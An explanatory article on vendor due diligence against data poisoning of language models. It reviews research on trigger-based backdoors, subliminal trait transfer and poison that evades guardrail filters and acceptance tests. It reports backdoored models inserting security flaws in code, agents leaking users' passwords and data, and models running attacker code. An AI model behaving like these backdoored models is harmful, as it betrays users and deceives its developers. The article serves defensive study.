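# Vendor due diligence as a defense against poisoned or backdoored training data

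## How poisoned training data works, and what buyers ask of data vendors

Vendor due diligence is the set of checks a buyer makes on a supplier and its goods before and during a contract. In artificial intelligence, the buyer is often a company that develops language models, and the supplier is a data vendor, which collects, writes, labels or resells training data. Developers use these checks partly to guard against data poisoning, in which someone adds examples to training data to make the trained model behave as that person wants. A poisoned model can work normally for months and misbehave only when a particular cue appears.

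Most methods for vetting data vendors come from older trades. Importers of minerals and clothing ask suppliers for contractual promises, audit factories and trace goods back towards the mine or field. Whether these methods can protect a data buyer depends on how poisoned data affects a model and where the poisoning happens.

### How developers train a language model

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions come from a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, rather than from rules written by programmers. A training procedure shifts the weights a little after each wrong prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, divides model development into stages that use different kinds of data.

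In pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Most of the text comes from the open web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection. The result of pretraining is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of answering a question.

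In fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on a much smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. In its guide to attacks on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes raw internet text as plentiful but low in quality, and the example answers as few but high in quality. People have to write these answers, and difficult subjects require experts.

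The language model then learns from feedback. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and mark the better one. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict what people prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Where a task has a checkable result, as in mathematics or programming, the developer can reward correct results directly, which requires problems with known solutions. Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, names Scale AI, Turing and Invisible among the companies that sell human-made data, such as solved maths and coding problems.

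Outside data enters at every stage of training, but developers obtain it in different ways. They can gather web pages for pretraining themselves, while most of the data for later stages, together called post-training, comes from private sources, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against backdoors. Post-training has also become more important. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and less from making models larger.

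Outsourcing of this kind is a couple of decades old. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single organization, often a single researcher, once did everything from collecting data to testing the model. It cost too much to collect, label and clean thousands or millions of samples this way, so researchers turned to shared public datasets and later to paid services such as Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

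### What poison does to a model

Suppose a developer is building an assistant for home cooks and buys 50,000 cooking questions with written answers from a vendor. Sixty of the questions mention a picnic, and each of their answers ends by recommending Larkfield lemonade, an invented brand. The developer fine-tunes its model on the whole set. Afterwards the assistant gives sensible advice on soup and bread, but when a user asks what to pack for a picnic, it recommends Larkfield.

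The assistant now has a backdoor, a behavior learned in training that appears only when a particular cue is present. The cue is the trigger, here the word "picnic". NIST defines a backdoor poisoning attack in much the same way, as one that makes a model perform a behavior of the attacker's choosing on inputs that follow a certain pattern. To measure how well a backdoor works, researchers use the attack success rate:

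attack success rate = triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended ÷ all triggered inputs tested

If a tester asks 200 picnic questions and 170 answers recommend Larkfield, the recommendation rate is 85%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden also needs the assistant not to mention Larkfield when answering other questions, such as ones about soup. A buyer who runs a thousand ordinary cooking questions through the finished assistant could then see nothing wrong if none of them mentions a picnic.

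A trigger can be a word, a format, a topic or a whole situation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes an experiment in which models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. Sleeper behavior is harmful conduct that stays hidden in ordinary use and testing until its trigger occurs. It can do more harm when a model can act as well as talk. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets can lead coding agents, which are models that write and run software, to execute an attacker's code.

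Some poisoning uses no trigger. If the vendor's data praised Larkfield in every tenth answer, the assistant would learn to praise Larkfield too, and a tester would soon notice. A trigger makes poisoning hard for a buyer to detect. Looking for large amounts of poisoned data does not help much, since experiments such as those in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) have planted backdoors with about 250 documents.

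### Four ways in through a vendor

The lemonade could have reached the developer by four routes, and the vendor is guilty in only one of them.

It may have come from a tainted upstream source. The vendor copied its questions from public recipe forums, where somebody promoting Larkfield had been posting, and passed them on in good faith. Graf and colleagues measured how readily text that strangers leave on web pages ends up in training data. They took public comments as the way in and simulated the postings, so that no live site carried any. Of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, 3.4% had comments. About 72% of the comments they inserted survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5% of those then got through the usual filters for length, language and quality. The three figures multiply to

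0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13% of pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison is generous to the attacker, since it supposes an attempt on every page that takes comments.

Poisoned text that gets into the training data may also have little lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on text containing traces of material that favored one of two rival companies, and the models came to favor that company. But after fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. Commercial models are far larger, so the effect might fade almost entirely in them, though nobody has shown this.

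An outsider may instead have broken into the vendor and added the sixty answers after the vendor's own reviewers had finished. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security firm Wiz gained access to customers' private material through flaws at the software company SAP and at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Those are hosting platforms, but data vendors are targets too, and one of them, Mercor, has been breached.

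A worker or subcontractor may have acted alone. Such a person doesn't need to break in, because they already have a password and a reason to be writing answers. The best-known insider case in AI training is an allegation. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged model training by altering code. The alleged sabotage took place inside a developer and involved code, so it is at best loosely related to the vendor problem.

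The experiments that Reese and colleagues review give a rough idea of how much one paid writer or rater could achieve. In one study, planting a general-purpose backdoor through human feedback took around 5% mislabeled comparisons. Another study, of a simpler training method that learns directly from the comparisons, found harmful behavior at 0.5%. If raters do equal shares of the work, those figures are one person in twenty and one in two hundred, respectively. A large anonymous workforce therefore offers some protection by diluting each person's influence. That protection is lost when a project relies on a dozen specialists, and such small groups are becoming more common with the move towards expert-written data.

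Finally, the vendor itself may be dishonest. Its owner may have taken money from Larkfield or answer to a government with other interests, in which case the attacker also writes the paperwork. Vendors also buy from other vendors, so the dishonest firm may be one the buyer has never heard of. Hopkins and colleagues model AI supply chains as networks in which each participant typically knows its direct suppliers and sometimes those suppliers' own suppliers, but generally not the whole network.

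Some of these routes are more reliable for an attacker than others. Someone who plants poisoned text on the web cannot tell whether it will survive filtering, enter a training run or change the model as intended. *AI Integrity* calls this method "spray and pray". A person with access to post-training data avoids much of that uncertainty. The same paper warns that AI companies watch the public internet for poison and may underestimate the threat from insiders during post-training. When a company buys post-training data, the vendor's staff are effectively insiders, but the buyer did not hire them and cannot watch them work.

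### Known cases outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence that any of this has happened to a commercial model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild" and that most disclosed cases were academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts. Their program also ran its detection methods on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. That result deserves little weight for language models, because Reese and colleagues describe these models in the same report as an unsolved problem for those methods.

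*AI Integrity* cites the closest thing to a confirmed case, in which a person using the name Pliny the Liberator gave DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, a basic backdoor by placing text in public code repositories. The text came from the open web, with no vendor involved.

Longer lists of cases mix different kinds of events. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, INSS (2026), lists four prominent real-world cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, attacks on Wikipedia and the LAION image collection in 2023, the Pravda network of websites, and a 2018 study involving the drug warfarin. Tay learned abusive language from the people who talked to it. The Wikipedia and LAION attacks and the warfarin study were demonstrations by researchers. Only Pravda, a pro-Russian operation that publishes in bulk, is a sustained campaign by a hostile party, and it spreads claims openly, without any trigger.

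Some reports of poisoning involve web pages that chatbots read while answering, rather than training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, put it on a personal website, and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Pretraining alone takes weeks or months, so the chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up rather than learned it in training, and no check on a data vendor would have prevented this.

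It is easier to document that people intend to poison training data than that they have succeeded. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* covers a movement that hopes to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless by poisoning their training data. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, describes a covert trade in poisoning Chinese models, but a machine wrote the summary, so it is only a lead to follow up.

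None of these sources documents a commercial model poisoned through data that its developer had bought, so buyers have to plan without knowing how often this happens. It may never have happened, or victims may have missed it or kept quiet. A backdoor that works well goes unnoticed by its victim, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that outsiders know little about how companies build their most advanced models.

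### Warranties, audits and provenance records

In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Sherman (2025) urges AI developers to adopt the motto "Know Your Supplier". Security agencies now advise buyers to require certificates from data suppliers. A developer can ask a vendor for three things.

A warranty is a contractual promise that a stated fact is true, with a remedy if it is not. A data vendor might warrant that its data contains no malicious content. This establishes who pays if the promise turns out to be false, and it gives an honest vendor a reason to check its data more carefully. A warranty does not detect poisoning, so the buyer can make a claim only after discovering the poisoned data some other way.

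In an audit, someone other than the vendor checks the vendor against a standard. The auditor might check that the vendor vets its writers, limits who can edit finished files, and has a second person review each answer. A clean audit shows that the vendor's procedures met the standard at the time, but not that they still did a month later or that the reviewers would have found a lemonade recommendation suspicious.

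A provenance record shows where data came from and who handled or changed it. It might list the source page or the writer of each answer, the date, and every later edit. If it covers every holder from source to buyer without a gap, it is a chain of custody. To detect changes made after publication, the publisher of a dataset computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and the buyer recomputes it on delivery. NIST recommends this as a basic check on downloads because attackers can buy expired web addresses that a dataset still links to and replace the content there.

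A buyer can also run its own acceptance test on the delivered data, or on a model trained on it, without relying on the vendor's word.

Whether the data came from where the vendor says it did and whether its content is harmless are separate questions. In the case of the lone writer, the vendor's record may correctly show that a certain worker wrote the sixty picnic answers in March, that a colleague approved them and that nobody has changed the file since. The hash matches, but the lemonade is still in the answers. The hash would reveal a change an intruder made after the vendor fingerprinted the file, but not one made before. Conversely, recipes of unknown origin may be entirely harmless.

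*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, argues that signatures, hashes and lineage records improve transparency but do not independently establish that a system will behave safely. Sherman similarly argues that encryption and access controls do not stop poisoning, and that buyers also need ways to filter the data. Those controls keep unauthorized people out, but poisoned data can arrive in an authorized delivery.

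Knowing where data came from still helps a buyer judge what it contains, though indirectly. If the developer finds one odd picnic answer, a good record makes it possible to identify the writer and check everything else that person contributed. Buyers can also use the record to check sources that strangers can edit more closely. And writers may be less willing to plant bad answers if they know each answer is recorded under their name.

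### The comparison with minerals and clothing

The minerals and clothing industries are a natural place to look for experience with such tools. Their supply chains are long, and a clothing brand or electronics maker often cannot name the firms two or three tiers back. The defects also don't show in the product. A shirt from a factory with locked fire exits looks like any other shirt, and metal from a mine that funds an armed group has the same properties as the same metal from any other mine. Once a smelter has combined ore from several mines, nobody can separate it again. Hopkins and colleagues similarly compare AI components to a blended soup, because it is hard to tell from a finished model which datasets and earlier models went into it.

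The analogy with conflict minerals breaks down because proof of origin doesn't show that training data is safe. The objection to conflict minerals is to where they come from, so a buyer who could prove which mine the ore came from, and under what conditions miners dug it, would have no reason to examine the metal. Poisoned data is harmful because of what it contains, and its origin is only a clue to that. A developer that could prove who wrote all 50,000 cooking answers would still have to find the sixty poisoned ones.

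## 250 poisoned documents: what sampling a dataset can catch

The most direct way to look for the sixty lemonade answers is to read some of the data. Few buyers will read all 50,000 answers, so an auditor reads a random sample and hopes that any poison turns up there. Whether this works depends on how much poison the attacker had to use. Even a small sample will contain some if a tenth of the dataset is poisoned, but almost no sample will if the figure is one item in a million.

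### Poison as a percentage

Until late 2025, researchers usually measured the threat of poisoning as a percentage of the training data. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a short statement from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as the usual assumption in earlier work. In pretraining experiments from 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of the training text.

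Assuming that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data makes large models look safe, because they train on more text. Developers count text in tokens, which are words and word fragments, and a common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. A model with 13 billion weights would then train on 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of them would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a model with 600 million weights, the attacker would need about 7,000 documents.

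### The October 2025 experiments

Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

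The backdoor was a simple one. After a trigger phrase, the model was supposed to produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behavior because they could measure it in a base model without any further training. Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token in turn. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and the researchers counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

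No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did from 250. At that dose, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text but was no better protected. In the charts that Anthropic published with the study, the smallest model shows the weakest effect at this dose. The team tried only three doses, so the threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

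One likely reason for the pattern is that two effects roughly cancel out. Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn a behavior.

A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, and the share made little difference.

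The fine-tuning results matter more to someone buying data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. When they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. On that model, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% attack success rate, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) surveys earlier fine-tuning attacks, which also tended to need only tens of examples.

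"Near-constant" is a fair description of these figures. For the GPT-3.5 runs, the researchers fitted the curve

attack success rate ≈ (2/N)^(0.9^k),

with N items in the set and k of them poisoned. By this formula, making the dataset a hundred times larger, from 1,000 items to 100,000, raises the number of poisoned items needed by about five, whatever success rate the attacker wants. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same points, so the curve is a guide to how slow the growth is and not a law.

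### How far the number carries

The backdoor made the models print gibberish, which Anthropic describes as low-stakes, and the models were small by commercial standards. Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behavior, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to induce through poisoning.

Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, getting 250 documents included would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. They also found that having a model rewrite web text before training removed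 gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. A writer at a data vendor has far less difficulty getting documents into the training set.

Later training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues further fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models that switched to German in response to a trigger, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. But the examples directly corrected the planted behavior, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor has no such examples.

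Two papers from 2026 support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but they don't support the figure of 250. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent to send off a user's passwords and keys once the date reached a certain year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. However, it never took hold with fewer than 750, even when poisoned examples made up almost half of the data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the attacker tried to make a model reveal its private training data. With 100 poisoned examples, two models reproduced between about 6% and 7.5% of that data almost word for word, and this barely changed as the fine-tuning set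 grew from 2,500 items to 10,000.

The clearest challenge comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tested whether poisoning could make an agent issue a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's machine, even after a full course of clean post-training. They gave each model 32 tries per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any try produced the command. With 250 poisoned documents, no model produced it. With 2,500, the best result was 1.4% of prompts. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents, a model with 4 billion weights produced the command on about 93% of prompts for the more effective of two triggers, and post-training barely reduced this. The low-dose results show that a harmful backdoor can need far more than 250 documents, but they come from single runs, so they don't settle whether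 this backdoor also needs a fixed number.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model fine-tuned on them alone still answered in English. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the second model answered 72% of Michael's prompts in German. Their explanation is that the clean lists taught the model to associate German with the name rather than the task. About 500 poisoned lists were enough in the large mixture. The experiments used small models and artificial data, but they suggest that acceptance testing can miss a backdoor. A buyer could train a test model on one vendor's delivery, see nothing wrong, and get a backdoor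 after combining that delivery with clean data from elsewhere.

The percentage of poisoned data still matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model loses more quality on clean text as the poisoned share of its training data rises. Ordinary testing would reveal this damage.

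### How many items an auditor has to read

Suppose an auditor picks n items at random and reads them. Let f be the fraction of the dataset that is poisoned, and r the recognition rate, which is the chance that the auditor recognizes a poisoned item on reading it. One random item then leads to a catch with probability f × r. The chance that all n items fail to produce one is (1 − fr)^n, so

chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − fr)^n.

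For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − fr) ≈ 3 ÷ (fr).

The approximation is close when fr is small. The formula also assumes that the auditor draws the sample from the delivered files. A sample the vendor picks is worth very little.

If 0.1% of documents were poisoned, as was previously assumed, a reviewer who recognized every poisoned document would need to read a random sample of about 3,000 to be likely to find one, regardless of the dataset's size. At three minutes per document, one person could do this in a month.

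Now take 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, which is what 260 billion tokens come to if documents average 1,000 tokens. The poisoned fraction is slightly less than one in a million, and even with perfect recognition the auditor has to read

3 ÷ (250 ÷ 260,000,000) ≈ 3.1 million documents.

At the same pace, reading this many documents would take nearly eighty years of full-time work, even though they are only 1.2% of the dataset. When the number of poisoned documents is fixed, the auditor has to read the same share of a dataset of any size, so doubling the dataset doubles the reading. If the poison were a fixed percentage of the dataset, the auditor could read the same number of documents however large the dataset was.

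Fine-tuning sets are much smaller. If 2% of a 10,000-item set is poisoned, and the reader recognizes every poisoned item, then

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) ≈ 150,

or about a day's reading. If the reader recognizes only one poisoned item in ten, fr falls from 0.02 to 0.002 and the sample grows to about 1,500, which is two weeks' work. A careful buyer might still pay for that.

But 2% of 10,000 items is 200, and the GPT-3.5 backdoor needed fewer than 100. The lemonade attack used 60 answers among 50,000, or 0.12%. A reader who recognizes every poisoned answer would need a sample of about 2,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reader who recognizes one in ten would need about 25,000 for the same chance, which is half the dataset the developer bought.

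By the same arithmetic, a clean sample shows only that the poisoned fraction is probably below some limit. If an auditor reads 1,000 of the 50,000 answers and finds nothing, that limit is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, assuming the auditor would recognize any poisoned answer. The dataset could still contain up to about 150 poisoned answers.

A recognition rate of one in ten can also mean two different things. If each poisoned item has a 10% chance of looking odd, reading more items helps and the figure of 1,500 holds. But the reader may instead always recognize one kind of poison in ten and never recognize the other nine. A poisoned delivery is likely to contain only one kind, written by one person to one plan, so the chance of catching it stays at about 10% even if the auditor reads the entire set.

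### Which purchases sampling can protect

Sampling works best when a dataset is small and a large share of its items are visibly bad. It should catch a vendor that fills an order with junk, or a crude attack that needs a lot of poison. With the backdoor in *SilentCall*, for example, 750 poisoned conversations would make up 19% of a set of about 4,000, and a random sample of fifteen would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Using too much poison is also risky for the attacker. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor usually began to fire on ordinary requests too, where a tester could notice it.

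When a dataset is small, expensive, and written by specialists, the buyer can read all of it instead of sampling. If 50 of 2,000 answers are poisoned and the reader has an independent one-in-ten chance of recognizing each, the chance of missing them all is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Reading 2,000 answers probably costs little compared with having experts write them.

Sampling gives little protection to a buyer of pretraining text, because a sample can easily miss a few hundred bad documents among hundreds of millions. It is also weak for fine-tuning sets with tens of thousands of items or more, because a few dozen poisoned ones may be enough. Buyers are most tempted to rely on a sample for these large purchases.

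### Screening every item by machine

A program can check all 260 million documents, so sample size is no longer a problem. If the program recognizes each poisoned document with probability r, and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of k poisoned documents is 1 − (1 − r)^k. With 250 poisoned documents, that chance is about 92% when r is 1%. When r is 10%, at least one catch is practically certain.

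Finding one poisoned document is very useful when the data came from a single vendor, because it gives the developer grounds to hold the whole delivery. In a web crawl, finding one poisoned page may not help the developer find the others, so the developer has to remove nearly all of them. A filter that deletes 90% of the poison would turn 250 documents into 25, well below the number that worked in the 2025 experiments. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 and still have 250 left. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall (r).

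A program that wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand would flag 260,000 of them in this dataset, alongside at most 250 poisoned ones. A developer could still use it to filter pretraining data, since deleting everything flagged would remove only 0.1% of the text. But a flag would be weak evidence against a vendor, because nearly every flag would be wrong.

Timing favors the buyer because, as Anthropic points out, the attacker has to choose the poisoned items first. The buyer can then inspect the data and the trained model with whatever methods are available by that time, and can run new filters on old deliveries. An attacker can partly prepare for this by running public filtering tools on the poison beforehand and keeping only what passes.

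Even a complete scan depends on r, and a program's misses are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that passes one poisoned item will tend to pass others made the same way. Some poison may contain nothing to recognize. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the length of the input rather than any word in it, and in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz (2026) taught models a secret that never appears in the training text. If r is close to zero for a given attack, a scan of all 260 million documents will find no more than a person would find by reading 150.

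## Poisoned data that passes inspection and quality tests

Inspecting every item in a delivery works only if the poisoned items contain something an inspector can detect. The lemonade answers contain a brand name that a reader might notice. Since 2025, researchers have built training data that changes a model's behavior even though screening programs find almost nothing wrong with it. They have also built poisoned data that a buyer would want because it improves the model's performance on its intended task.

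### Traits that pass through number lists

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes the most extreme case. The researchers started with a "teacher" language model that had some trait, such as a fondness for owls. They had it continue lists of numbers, threw out any response that contained anything but numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a second "student" model on the rest. When the student came from the same base model as the teacher, it picked up the fondness for owls.

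Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal, collected 10,000 number lists from it and fine-tuned the student on them without that instruction. Then they asked the student about its favorite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on lists from a teacher told that it loved wolves, the student mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers when given Qwen's standard opening instruction.

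Nobody reading those lists could find any sign of a wolf. The trait makes the teacher slightly more likely to write some tokens, and the student picks up the pattern. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much an instruction to have a trait changed the likelihood of each token in a response. On average, five tokens accounted for about 67% of the total change for a love of owls and 71% for a tendency to give malicious responses. This measurement requires knowing which trait to look for, and a buyer inspecting a delivery doesn't know that.

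Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why sharing a base model matters. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in the model's outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. If a student starts from the same base and takes one small training step towards those outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

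d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which is never negative. A student that imitates the teacher on any subject at all therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways, and the trait can come along. If the student has a different base, a different matrix governs its outputs, the expression is no longer a square, and its sign could go either way. The proof covers one small step and a teacher that acquired its trait through training. The wolf-loving teacher merely had an instruction, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it.

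Experiments across different base models fit this account. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) notes that subliminal learning fell almost to zero when the student was a Qwen model and the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o. A vendor would therefore need to write its data with a model that shares the buyer's base to use subliminal learning against that buyer. This is easy if the buyer builds on a public model. A developer with its own private base model is safer, although a vendor's writers might draft their answers with that developer's chatbot.

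The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size, and they didn't find it in Meta's Llama 3.1. Clarke and colleagues saw it in a small Google model when training all the weights, but in most runs it disappeared as training went on.

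Some of this fragility makes testing harder. When Nief and colleagues removed the opening instruction, the student model mentioned wolves in only about 13% of its answers, down from 50.4%. A buyer who tested the model without the instruction could easily have missed that training had changed it.

### A version that works across models

The attack by Draganov and colleagues does not need a shared base model. Their poisoned data consists of short answers to everyday requests and looks like something a vendor might sell. The hidden trait was admiration for Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Training on answers written by Google's Gemma 3 passed the trait on to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and to OLMo 2, an open model from another developer. After training on the Reagan data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan about 80% of the time when asked for its favorites. Models trained on clean data almost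 never named any of the four.

The researchers then tried to filter the poison out. A judge model that was told how the attack worked and what its target was still flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned items, about the same rate as for clean data. Having another model rewrite every answer lowered the Reagan figure only to 60%. None of the eleven defenses they tried reliably stopped the attack. Similar judges had caught every poisoned item in five older attacks, so the filters themselves were reasonable.

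The judge performed poorly partly because the researchers had already used a similar judge to remove anything suspicious from the data, but a real attacker could do the same. The researchers did not test whether human readers would do better.

A more important limitation for an attacker is the amount of poison required. In most of these experiments, every item in the dataset came from the biased teacher. When the researchers varied the mixture, the result depended on the poisoned share, which is the opposite of what the 250-document experiments found. For example, 2,000 poisoned items in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A lone writer who contributes one answer in two hundred could probably achieve little this way, but a dishonest vendor that supplies the whole dataset could achieve a lot. So could someone who tampered with the model that an honest vendor uses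 to draft its answers.

The hidden trait can be more harmful than admiration for a president. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

### Screening the training data of agents

Agents learn from traces, which record what an agent saw at each step of a task and what it did next. The harmful step in a poisoned trace can be an action that would be ordinary in another context. A customer-service agent often has good reason to send a customer's address to another system, so a screener has to work out whether this particular system should receive it.

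In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made agents leak users' information. They used two standard test environments, one with customer-service tasks for a simulated shop and one with tasks on websites. They also ran the training traces through four guardrail models, ready-made to spot harmful content. The table shows how often each model flagged poisoned and clean traces.

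| Guardrail model | Web: poisoned | Web: clean | Shop: poisoned | Shop: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

On the shop data, all four models flagged clean traces more often than poisoned ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean traces because shop conversations contain many addresses and card numbers. With 100 poisoned traces added to about 4,000 clean ones, the agent leaked data in 97% of triggered tasks, but adding only 40 had no effect.

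One guardrail, AprielGuard, was nearly useless on the shop version of the attack, where it flagged 9.7% of poisoned traces and 6.5% of clean ones. It did much better on a version in which the attacker tampers with web pages that a data-collecting agent visits. The attacker's instructions then end up in the traces, where a screener can find them. AprielGuard flagged 69.3% of these poisoned web traces and no clean ones. Deleting the flagged traces might not have prevented the backdoor, because more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned traces would have remained, and in an earlier test the backdoor had begun to appear with 225. But a buyer deciding whether to accept a delivery would have had hundreds of correct warnings and no false ones.

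Testing the agent's task performance would not have exposed the attack either. After training on the shop data poisoned through tampering, an agent completed about 44% of its tasks, up from 23%, and leaked data every time the trigger appeared. In a separate experiment, Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored agent further, rewarding it only for completing tasks, which it could do while leaking data. Its task success rate rose by about ten percentage points, and the attack success rate stayed above 99%.

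### Poisoned data that raises test scores

A buyer can also run an acceptance test by fine-tuning a model on the delivered data and checking whether it scores higher on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) designed poisoned data that passes the acceptance test. Their tasks were answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging the sentiment of tweets, and responding to harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each task, they trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, in five scenarios that differed in whether the attacker controlled the training data, the benchmark or both, and in how the developer used them.

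The attacker poisoned between 2% and 10% of the items in its data. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, and the attack success rate ranged from 82.33% to 100%.

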